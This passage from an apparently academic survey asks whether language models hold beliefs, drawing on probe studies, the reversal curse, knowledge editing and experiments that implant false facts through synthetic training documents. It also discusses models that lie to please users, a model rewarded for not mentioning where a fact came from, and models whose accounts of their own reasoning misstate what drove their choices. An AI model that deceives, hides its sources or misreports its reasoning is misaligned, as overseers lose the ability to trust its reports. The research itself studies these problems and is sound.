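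The negation condition is stricter than a ban on contradictory pairs, since it also counts professions of ignorance and denials of plain consequences against the model. Suppose a model writes a guidebook of 100 claims and adds that at least one of them is wrong. It has denied the conjunction of its claims, which plainly follows from them, so the admission counts against it. The probability rules explain why such an admission can be reasonable, but Schwitzgebel's conditions don't include degrees of belief. He could reply that one admission is still rare, or that a conclusion from 100 premises doesn't follow "straightforwardly", to use his word. Both replies seem fair, but they depend on the vagueness of his terms, which he calls "a feature, not a bug".

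Two of the conditions also refer to the model's other beliefs*, so we can't test one belief* by itself. If a model fails to conclude that the museum is closed today, we need to know whether it had the right date before we count the failure against its belief* that the museum is closed on Mondays.

### Iron, cobalt and Paris

Schwitzgebel judged that the language models of early 2025 did not meet these conditions in general. They made things up, changed their answers, lost track of their commitments, and were easy to talk into a statement and then out of it. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles were better than eggs, it sometimes picked waffles, sometimes eggs, and sometimes neither until he pressed it.

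On 11 March 2025 he asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron. It then said that manganese has atomic number 25, so the element in question has number 27, "which is iron". Next it listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

This reply contains a good inference. The model counted two places from 25, found cobalt at 27 and said so, but it never withdrew its first answer. A person who blurted out "iron" and then worked out that it was cobalt would normally say that she had been wrong. Drawing the right conclusion isn't enough for belief* if the model is just as ready to assert something incompatible with it.

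The example is more than a year and a half old, and Schwitzgebel himself wrote that the situation was changing fast. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) report that they could predict many of a highly capable model's answers from a single inferred degree of belief, but had much less success with weaker models.

Even in 2025 Schwitzgebel made an exception for common knowledge. Models were very stable on the claim that Paris is the capital of France, and they connected it well with other claims. He thinks this is probably enough for belief*, particularly since people are far from consistent themselves. It is hard to say where a model's beliefs* end and its "wobbly responding" begins. He doesn't expect a sharp line, and recommends attributing a belief* when the attribution is good enough for the purpose.

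He illustrates the purpose with a robot that assists a nurse. We want to know whether it will go straight to the drawer where the pills are or have to search the room, and "It knows where the pills are" is a convenient way to say that it will go straight there. If somebody moves the pills while the robot is away, we can explain why it goes to the old drawer by saying that it thinks they are still there. A sophisticated robot would also tell other people that the pills were in that drawer, ask whether someone had moved them, and not offer the patient an empty hand. The same information would then guide its movements, its answers and its response to finding the pills gone.

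On this approach, a model could believe* something for one purpose and not for another. A tourist might reasonably say that a chatbot knows the opening hours if it gets them right nine times in ten, while a company that lets it sell tickets might not say so. This would be odd for belief itself, at least if beliefs are stored sentences, but it is less odd for belief*, which Schwitzgebel offers as a convenient way of talking.

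### A state that marks claims as true

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. An economist can learn what a person thinks by offering them bets, but a chatbot can't collect winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can read and change any number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth. This would be a state that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely to be true, and that the model uses to work out what to write.

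They give four criteria for calling such a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more it helps to think of it as a belief.

Accuracy requires that, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers, most of the sentences the state marks as true are true. This is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the state works across subjects, so that a probe that works for cities also works for plants. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this as a practical requirement, because a state that we had to find again for each subject would be of little use.

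Coherence requires the beliefs attributed to a model to be consistent and rich. All-or-nothing beliefs must be logically consistent "or near enough", and degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, at least approximately. Rewording a sentence should not change the belief attributed. To be rich, the beliefs must also cover logical combinations of sentences. If we can read a model's credence in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author", the same method should give us its credence in the two joined by "and".

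Together these parts give a testable requirement. Suppose a probe gives 0.95 for the sentence about Paris and 0.90 for the sentence about Proust. The credence in their conjunction should be at least 0.85, because its uncertainty should not exceed the sum of theirs, 0.05 and 0.10. It should also be no higher than 0.90, because a conjunction is never more probable than either sentence alone. A reading of 0.30 or 0.97 would therefore violate the requirement.

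Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly because it lets us say what a model's view is. If a model gave very different credences to "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we wouldn't know which credence to take as its view. Researchers can also test for coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is odd and that it is even.

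A model can be coherent in this sense without making inferences when it needs them. The probe measures how the model represents a sentence when a researcher presents that sentence. A model might mark "The museum is closed on Mondays", "Today is Monday" and "The museum is closed today" as true when shown each one, yet fail to infer the third from the first two while advising a visitor.

### What happened when the sentences said "not"

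Herrmann and Levinstein's interest in coherence comes partly from an earlier experiment of their own. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. To check that a probe had found truth in general, they trained it on several subjects and tested it on another. The probe did well, which looked like a step towards a lie detector. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, noticed that the statements contained almost no negations.

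They repeated the work on Meta's LLaMA 30b model and got similar results. Then they negated some of the statements about science and companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

In the first round, they used probes trained without any statements, negated or otherwise, about the subject being tested. In the second, they trained new probes on all the original statements, including those whose negations they were about to test, and on negated statements about the other subject. The ranges below cover the three model layers from which they took activations.

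| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements, first round | Negated statements, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Probes that scored above 80 per cent on scientific facts fell to roughly 40 to 60 per cent when the statements contained negations. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that accompanied truth in the training statements. They compare this to a program that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand behind them, and so labels a cow on a beach as a camel.

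A score of 37 per cent is clearly worse than guessing, which suggests that some probes systematically mislabelled negated sentences. They may have been responding to the familiar statement inside the negation, which would let them do well on the original statements without any representation of truth.

The experiment shows that the probes failed, but not that LLaMA 30b had incoherent beliefs, since the model might have represented the truth of negated sentences somewhere the probes didn't pick up. It also shows that high accuracy on a narrow set of sentences is poor evidence of belief. Requiring coherence across negation would have exposed the problem.

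### Coherent for the wrong reason

It might seem better to build coherence into the search from the beginning. Collin Burns and colleagues did this with a method called contrast-consistent search, which doesn't tell the probe which sentences are true. It gives the probe pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the sentence and p⁻ its output for the negation, training makes the following penalty as small as possible on average:

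(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises a pair of outputs that don't add up to 1. The second penalises outputs near 0.5, since a probe could otherwise avoid every penalty by outputting 0.5 each time. Outputs of 0.60 and 0.40 add up to 1 but incur a penalty of 0.40², or 0.16, while outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 incur a penalty of only 0.0001. The method therefore pushes the probe towards extreme outputs. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that we therefore can't read these outputs as the model's credences, because a model that was only 60 per cent sure would still produce a reading near 0 or 1.

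A probe can also easily meet the coherence criterion by detecting which sentence in a pair contains "not" and giving one sentence nearly 1 and the other nearly 0, whatever the sentences are about. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the probes still did it consistently on Levinstein and Herrmann's statements.

Such a probe could call "The museum is closed on Mondays" true and its negation false, and also call "The museum is open on Mondays" true and its negation false. Each pair is coherent by itself, but the two pairs contradict each other. Testing a wider range of sentences would reveal the problem, but Herrmann and Levinstein think that no amount of coherence would be enough. A model could represent what most Westerners believe, which might be roughly coherent too, without believing it.

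### Changing a belief to see what follows

The use criterion comes closest to requiring inference. It requires the model to use the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, when it determines what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the test with an imagined case. It is raining, and a user who wants to stay dry asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the state that marks "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as true and push it towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, on the grounds that it offers some temporary protection, the change is evidence that the state was guiding its advice.

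It matters which wrong answer the model gives. Almost any clumsy change to a model's activations can make its answers worse, so a recommendation to take the apple might show only that the researchers had damaged something. But a sensible person who doubted that umbrellas work would choose the newspaper. Conclusions that would be reasonable if the altered state's content were true are much better evidence that the model reasons with that state.

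The actual experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein describe is more limited. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered activations that seemed to encode truth, then checked how well a model could label statements as true or false. If altering a state reliably makes the labels less accurate, the model was probably using that state to label statements. But the model might use the state only for labeling. Stich would not then count it as a belief, because it would have a single use, like his stored rules of grammar.

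Researchers testing for grammatical number know which verb to expect, but broader tests are difficult because we don't know what a given belief should make a model do. For example, an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs about the museum, but they would tell visitors different things.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change over time. They hesitate to require stability while developers are still adjusting the weights. They think it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to survive new information within a conversation, but they don't require it.

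In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought it possible that no language model had a state that met their criteria. The evidence has since improved. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four criteria to a range of models and found that large ones did well on accuracy. Pushing activations in the directions their probes had identified reliably changed what the models did, which supports use. Training probes on varied data gave results that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how coherent a state must be, so we can't tell whether this meets their criterion, but it makes the states more belief-like than poor coherence would.

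Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. The negation experiment illustrates this fragility. But the use criterion already meets part of the objection, because a state satisfies it only if altering the state changes what the model writes. The remaining disagreement is about which behaviour to look at, and a change in the model's advice would be stronger evidence of belief than a change in its labels.

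### Representing and acting

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) collect conditions for belief from existing theories, rather than proposing a new definition, and ask how well language models meet those conditions. They conclude that having beliefs requires both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act.

One account considers five conditions on representation. An internal state should carry information about the world and influence what the system does. That influence should fit ordinary patterns of reasoning. The state's structure should mirror that of what it represents, and the state should have arisen from a selection process, which training might provide.

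The condition about ordinary reasoning, taken from Fodor, is the one that concerns inference. For this condition, Goldstein and Levinstein look for world models rather than listing the inferences a believer must draw. World models are internal representations of how things are and how they affect one another, general enough for a system to apply to new cases.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but probes could still recover from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited this information, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and a model trained only on games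 that began with three of them did just as well on games that began with the fourth.

This is a kind of inference from the board position to the possible moves. But as far as the experiment shows, the model uses information about a square only to help predict the next move. Someone who believes that a corner square is black could also conclude that her opponent is winning or, if they have a bet on the game, that she owes him a drink. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, and that other researchers think the model relies partly on thousands of narrow rules. So the example is good evidence that the model represents the board, but much weaker evidence that it has beliefs about it.

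They also accept that there may be no fact about how closely a system must approximate ordinary reasoning. A robotic vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to a small extent. They think language models meet them to a much greater extent. They consider the case for representation quite strong.

They are less sure about action. On the interpretationist view they discuss, we attribute beliefs and desires together. To believe that the museum is closed on Mondays is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that and your other beliefs were true. An agent that had this belief and wanted to get its user into the museum would book tickets for Tuesday. This also requires inference, but the conclusion is a plan instead of a further belief.

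Language models once took few actions from which we could judge their beliefs, but many now run as agents. An agent that writes software can divide a large task into smaller ones, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. We naturally say that such an agent believes a certain file contains a bug and wants to fix it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention several reasons for caution: the user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies with no unified set of goals behind it.

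### Can an unstable system have beliefs?

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that changing the context can easily modify a model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

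One reply that Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, which resembles Chalmers's view, is that each session produces a different agent, so no agent contradicts itself when answers differ between sessions. This view has some support, because within a session a model can pursue a difficult goal, such as winning at chess, with some success.

But this reply makes coherence easier to achieve by giving each conversation its own believer. We then can't find incoherence by comparing answers from different conversations, which is how we would usually test whether rewording a question matters. We could still find it within one conversation, such as the one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave both iron and cobalt as its answer. Saying that the believer had changed between the first line and the last would be a poor defence, because any system would be coherent if we could divide it finely enough.

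Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that the instability is only apparent. A model might have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without changing its beliefs. Its inconsistency would then be evidence of lying.

The goal of pleasing users would explain some inconsistencies better than others. A model that agrees with whatever opinion its user expresses may well be trying to please. But a user who asks whether a museum is "shut" wants the same thing as one who asks whether it is "closed", so that goal wouldn't explain why they got different answers. To test the suggestion, researchers could vary what the user seems to want separately from the wording. They would also need evidence of the model's beliefs besides its statements, since the suggestion is that its statements are unreliable.

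The two proposals treat lying differently. A model that consistently lied about the museum would fail Schwitzgebel's conditions for the belief* that it is closed on Mondays, unless we added an exception for lying. Herrmann and Levinstein could still attribute the belief to the model if it internally marked the claim as true and used that marking to construct its lies.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer their replies as ideas to develop, and they find the evidence inconclusive. They also think instability is a problem for representationalists. If an internal representation doesn't steadily guide behaviour across different prompts, it is doubtful that it plays the role of a belief, however accurate it is.

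They are more confident that language models can change their minds. In reply to Helton, they suggest that a model could have beliefs in its temporary activations, which change in response to a user's message, even if the fixed information in its weights guided its output without counting as belief.

### How many lapses are too many?

One of the models in the museum example advised against a Monday visit only after it was reminded of the closing day. Under all three proposals, that lapse would be weak evidence by itself. For Schwitzgebel, it would matter how often the lapse happened. For Herrmann and Levinstein, it would matter whether the model had marked the claim as true when it gave the bad advice, and whether strengthening that mark improved the advice. For Goldstein and Levinstein, it would matter whether the model normally planned around the closing day, and whether small changes in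 the request made it stop doing so.

None of these criteria specifies how many failures would show that the model had no such belief. Schwitzgebel lets the answer depend on our purposes, and Herrmann and Levinstein replace the yes-or-no question with one of degree. The interpretationist standard that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose elsewhere, which Smolin and Wilder quote, is also open-ended. Under it, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by assuming that it has them and is rational. This vagueness is reasonable because any exact figure would be arbitrary, but it means two researchers could agree about every result and still disagree about whether the model believed the museum was closed.

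| | Belief* (Schwitzgebel) | Representation of truth (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Representation and action (Goldstein and Levinstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to paraphrases | Implied, since the model must answer consistently | Required, by degrees | No rule, but sensitivity to wording counts against belief |
| No contradictory pair | Required, with rare exceptions | Required, by degrees | No separate rule |
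| Single-premise obvious closure | Required when the conclusion matters to what the model writes | Follows from the probability rules, as far as the model obeys them | Some ordinary reasoning, with no list of inferences |
| Several-premise obvious closure | Required when the conclusion matters to what the model writes | Required only within the limits set by adding up uncertainties | Some ordinary reasoning, including from beliefs and goals to plans |
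| Consistency of the whole set | Plain conflicts should be rare | "Near enough", if beliefs are all-or-nothing | Not required |
| Full closure | Not required | Not required in practice, since the standards are approximate | Not required |
| Probability rules | Not mentioned | Approximately, if beliefs come in degrees | Not required |
| Sensible revision | Stable unless contrary evidence appears | Left open | Possible within a conversation |
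| Where to look | Behaviour | Internal states, checked by their effect on behaviour | Both |
| Failure tolerated | As much as suits the purpose | Any amount, but more failure makes a state less belief-like | No stated limit; severe instability might rule out belief |

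## Do language models draw the consequences of what they have learned?

A language model may have learned which day a museum is closed and advise tourists not to visit that day, without having inferred the advice from the closing day. Guidebooks print both, so the model could have learned each separately from its training text. To test whether a model is making an inference, researchers give it a claim that is unlikely to be in its training text, usually a false or invented one, and check whether it also accepts what follows from that claim.

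In experiments from 2023, models could often repeat a new claim they had been taught but failed to draw its consequences. Models have done better in more recent experiments, largely because researchers have found better ways to teach them such claims.

### Missing belief or weak reasoning?

Suppose developers train a model on the invented claim that the Harwick Museum is closed on Mondays. The model states the claim when asked, but still recommends visiting on a Monday. It may have only learned to produce the sentence without believing it, or it may believe the claim but be bad at working out what follows from it.

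To help separate these explanations, the researchers start a new conversation, state the closing day in it, and ask for advice again. If the model still recommends Monday, it can't make the inference even when given the premise, so its earlier failure is poor evidence that it lacks the belief. If it now suggests Tuesday, it can make the inference, and the earlier failure came from what it learned or from retrieving it. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) uses the terms "open-book" for questions that come with the relevant text and "closed-book" for questions that a model must answer from what it has stored.

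The control doesn't distinguish a model that lacks a belief from one that has it but fails to use it. The woman who forgot the opening hours on her way to the museum would also have given the right answer if someone had read her the notice. Passing the control doesn't show that a model believes the premise either, since the model could work out what follows from a claim it takes to be false.

The premises also have to be easy to find. In a test from *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model had to combine two facts about drugs, for example by identifying the drug that inhibits two given proteins and then looking up its potency. With a collection of 500 facts in its context, the model answered 6 of 19 questions correctly. When a retrieval system supplied only the relevant facts, it answered 15 correctly. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model couldn't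 combine two facts.

### Learning a fact in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training data included 30 wordings of each fact. For each fact they later tested, the name came before the description in every wording or after it in every wording.

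| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

A model that could describe Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time" couldn't say who directed it. It didn't even give her name a higher probability than a random name from the training set. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" arguably express the same proposition. If they do, the model failed one of the mildest standards of coherence, which is to give the same answer to paraphrases.

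Berglund and colleagues report that a model can reverse such a sentence when the sentence is in its context, so weak reasoning doesn't explain this result. Poor recall is a better explanation, and people have a similar problem. A student of German may know that "Schnee" means snow but fail to come up with "Schnee" when asked for the German word. She would probably recognise it in a list, though, whereas GPT-3 did no better than chance at something close to a recognition test. GPT-3 could use what it had learned in only one direction, which makes what it had learned look more like one of Stich's isolated states than a belief.

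Facts that a model learned in its original training can show the same pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents' names, it could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. They suggest that the training text more often mentions the celebrity first. They also point out that developers may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which would lower the second score.

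Later work suggests that the problem depends on how a model is trained. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that training on text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal test on which Meta's Llama scored zero. The original result is therefore good evidence about certain models and facts, but it doesn't show that language models in general can't believe what they read.

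### Edits that don't spread

Knowledge editing is the attempt to change a fact that a model has stored, usually by altering some of its weights, without retraining the whole model. Developers might use it to update a footballer's club after he transfers. A successful edit should also change the model's answers about his league and perhaps his country of residence, but not about his mother.

In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested thousands of edits for such consequences. One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also output that Prince is Nicholas's brother. If it correctly identifies Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records, it should output that the founder of Paisley Park Records has a brother called Nicholas.

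Cohen and colleagues counted only edits after which the model gave the new answer to a direct question, and they left out test questions that depended on other facts the model didn't know. Even so, the editing methods averaged only 38 to 66 per cent correct on the remaining questions. In one of the worst cases, the model GPT-J drew 5.5 per cent of the logical consequences of edits about well-known people and things.

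They also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the context, after the words "Imagine that". With edits to randomly chosen facts, this raised a small Llama model's average score from 48.7 to 82.5 per cent, so the model could draw many of the conclusions that it missed after an edit to its weights. But "Imagine that" introduces a supposition, so the higher score is evidence of reasoning ability and not of belief.

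Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give a reason why editing one belief might not change related ones. An edit typically makes a model more likely to produce one continuation, such as "Cowboy Carter" after "Beyoncé's latest album is". The model's earlier training may not have taught it to treat such a small adjustment as new information and revise its other beliefs to match. If the model misses a consequence of the edit, the editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating its training text without trying to be consistent.

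It can also be hard to say what the consequences of a new fact are. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. To get a clear standard, Hase and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on text about a simplified world in which, for example, a person's school affects how likely they are to have a given occupation. Suppose 80 per cent of one school's graduates are architects. If researchers edit the model to record that Anna studied there, and the text contains nothing else relevant about her, the model should give a probability of about 0.80 that she is an architect. Hase and colleagues calculated the correct probabilities after each edit and found that the model's probabilities consistently differed from them.

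These results are better evidence about editing than about belief. If an edit changes only how a model completes certain sentences, we shouldn't expect it to produce a belief, and its failure to do so is weak evidence about what the model learned in ordinary training.

### Baking cakes at 450 degrees

A better test would teach a model a false claim in roughly the way it learned true ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this and compared the results with those of prompting and editing. They call what they measure "belief depth", meaning how closely an implanted claim behaves like one that the model learned in its original training. It has three dimensions:

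- Generality: the model uses the claim in relevant tasks, including ones that are only indirectly connected with it.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the claim when it examines its own view or when someone challenges it.
- Internal representations: inside the model, the claim looks like a true statement.

They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) and used the most convincing one. To edit the weights directly, they used a recent method called AlphaEdit and broke each claim and its background story into single-sentence edits. For the third method, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that another model had written as if the claim were true. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web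 pages to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

One of the false claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of task to test how widely the model applied this claim. They gave it jobs that depended on the claim, such as writing the software for a smart oven. They also asked about the claim's direct consequences without mentioning the baking temperature, for example by asking what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. Finally, they asked for rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. To use the claim in that estimate, the model has to reason that hotter ovens wear out sooner, so bakeries would replace parts more often and maintenance would cost more.

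Models trained on the documents generally used the false claims in all these tasks, as did prompted models. Directly edited models often picked up one aspect of a claim but failed to connect it with the rest. The training documents did not resemble a request to program an oven, so their effect on such tasks differs considerably from the results of 2023. In one case, a false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

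The comparison also controls for weak reasoning. When the claims were in its prompt, Llama could draw the consequences of most of them, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain its poor performance after direct editing.

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to produce them. At the low end, the documents were paraphrases of a single text. More varied documents made little difference to the models' answers to direct questions, but made the models much better at using the claim in indirect tasks. Direct questions about a claim are therefore not enough to show how far a model reasons with it.

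The generality results may overstate how well the models draw consequences, for two reasons. First, the documents described a whole world in which the claim was true, and the outline behind them included some of the claim's implications, so a model may sometimes have repeated a consequence it had read. This seems less likely for a bakery's maintenance budget than for its safety rules. Second, Slocum and colleagues used another model to judge whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and left out responses that fitted neither clearly. A model that often gave vague answers could therefore still score well.

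### Which claims stayed shallow?

How deep a claim went depended heavily on how plausible it had been to begin with.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Generally used and kept under challenge; strict probes couldn't tell it from a truth |
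| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Generally used and kept under challenge; strict probes missed three claims out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Generally used and kept under challenge, but strict probes identified it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used less reliably and often abandoned under challenge; strict probes identified it |

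The success with events after the training data ended is less impressive than it looks. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and implanted the claim that they hadn't happened. Llama already found that claim plausible before it was trained to believe it.

The gravity example is the most interesting for anyone who ties belief to inference. Doubling the distance between two bodies divides the gravitational force between them by four, but under an inverse cube law the force would be divided by eight. After training, the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues gave it a text that stated the law and asked it to find the errors, it could identify the law as false. The model resembles a person with fragmented beliefs. On Schwitzgebel's conditions, its readiness to call the law false would count against its having the belief* that the law is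 true, however many problems it solved using the law.

The shallowness of the implanted false law of gravity may be a sign that the model's existing beliefs about physics are well connected. The false law conflicts with much of what the model knows about planets, tides and falling objects. If those beliefs support one another, a claim that contradicts them should be hard to implant. A model that resists an egregious falsehood therefore need not be less of a believer than one that accepts it.

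Giving models more room to reason in writing didn't usually make them abandon an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this with six claims in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that can reason before it answers. They let it write up to about 1,200 tokens. In one example, it mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, considered both that and the implanted 450°F, and still chose 450°F.

The evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. The probes did the same for prompted models, even though those models often gave up the claims when challenged. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and searched for any feature that separated the false ones from truths. Only the more plausible claims passed this test.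 But a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. The synthetic documents contained more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

If we knew that a model held a certain false belief, we could use it to test our methods for detecting beliefs. *Believe It or Not* doesn't quite provide such a model. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out, researchers check whether a belief was implanted with essentially the same methods they would use to detect it in any other model.

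### "According to the prompt"

Prompting worked well in the generality tests, but a model can use a claim from its prompt while treating it as someone else's claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts inside a labelled tag in Qwen3-8B's system prompt. When the model answered in line with a false fact, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt.

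They then trained it on documents about thousands of other false facts, putting each document's fact in the tag, to see whether it would learn to treat any tagged fact as its own knowledge. Their "belief rate" counts a response only if the model acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt as the source. On simple questions about facts it hadn't been trained on, the rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent with 100 training facts and 86 per cent with 10,000.

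Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes, and say that behaviour alone can't show whether it really does. They therefore also looked inside the models with a tool that translates intermediate activations into words. When the original model processed text that relied on a tagged false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the tool's output. For the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts. This suggests that the trained model wasn't internally marking the fact as false, at least in a form the tool could detect.

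In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the facts without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose again on some tests, but they warn that the model might only have learned not to mention its source. The same worry applies to any test of belief that developers also use in training.

### Two stored facts that never meet

A model that has learned two facts properly may still be unable to combine them. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a small model that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. Each fact linked one symbol to another, as "The painting is in the Harwick Museum" links a painting to a museum. A two-step question required combining two such facts, as in "On which day is the painting's museum closed?"

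The model learned every fact individually and was trained on two-step questions about some of them. It could answer new two-step questions only if the fact needed for the second step was among those it had been trained to combine. Otherwise, its accuracy stayed near chance, however long the training continued.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the order in which the network computes. Information passes through its layers one after another. For the painting question, the lower layers identify the museum, so the upper layers have to retrieve its closing day. But when the model learned the closing day as a separate fact, the lower layers retrieved it, and the upper layers only turned the result into an output. The fact is therefore stored in the lower layers, where the second step can't use it. The stored grammatical rule in Stich's example was similarly unavailable to the student's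 reasoning.

When Zhang and colleagues changed the model so that information passed through the same layers twice, it could answer all the types of two-step question. Writing down an intermediate answer should help in a similar way. Once "the Harwick Museum" is in the context, the model can start again from its lowest layers and look up the closing day as if asked about it directly. A model that fails without written reasoning may therefore succeed with it, using the same stored facts.

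Whether this matters for belief depends on the theory. A dispositionalist has little reason to care if a model draws a conclusion silently or in writing, as long as it does so reliably when it needs to. A representationalist could say that the model believed both facts all along but that its architecture prevented it from combining them. On either view, a two-step question that the model must answer without written reasoning is a poor test of whether it believes the two facts.

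These were small models working with symbols, and large ones may store facts differently. It is also unclear, as *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes, whether large models break such a question into steps or encode the combined relation as a whole. A model that had stored a direct association between the painting and the closing day would answer correctly without inferring anything.

### Asking a model what mattered

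Asking a model which considerations it relied on would save work if we could trust the answer. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how far we can trust it. They had models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most to their choice.

From each model's earlier choices, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight it gave to each attribute. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy, 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for adherence (how well patients keep to the treatment). Drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and two levels better on adherence, and the drugs are equal on durability. Multiplying each weight by the difference in levels gives contributions of 1.2, −0.9 and 1.0, which total 1.3. If we ignore any general preference for the option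 labelled A, the probability of choosing drug A is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)) ≈ 0.79.

Efficacy makes the largest contribution, so by this method it drove the choice. A report from the model that adherence mattered most would not match its behaviour.

Across four families of models, including GPT-5-mini, the method correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. The model named the attribute with the largest estimated contribution in only 61.0 per cent of cases. The model's report and the estimate disagreed 42 per cent of the time when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, as with efficacy and adherence, but 11 per cent of the time when they were far apart.

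The estimate could be wrong, so Freedman and Toni also tried removing attributes in 314 cases where the model's report differed from the estimate. Removing the attribute identified by the estimate changed the choice in 59.2 per cent of these cases, compared with 36.0 per cent for the attribute the model had named. This is good evidence that the estimate was right more often than the model's report about what had influenced the choice.

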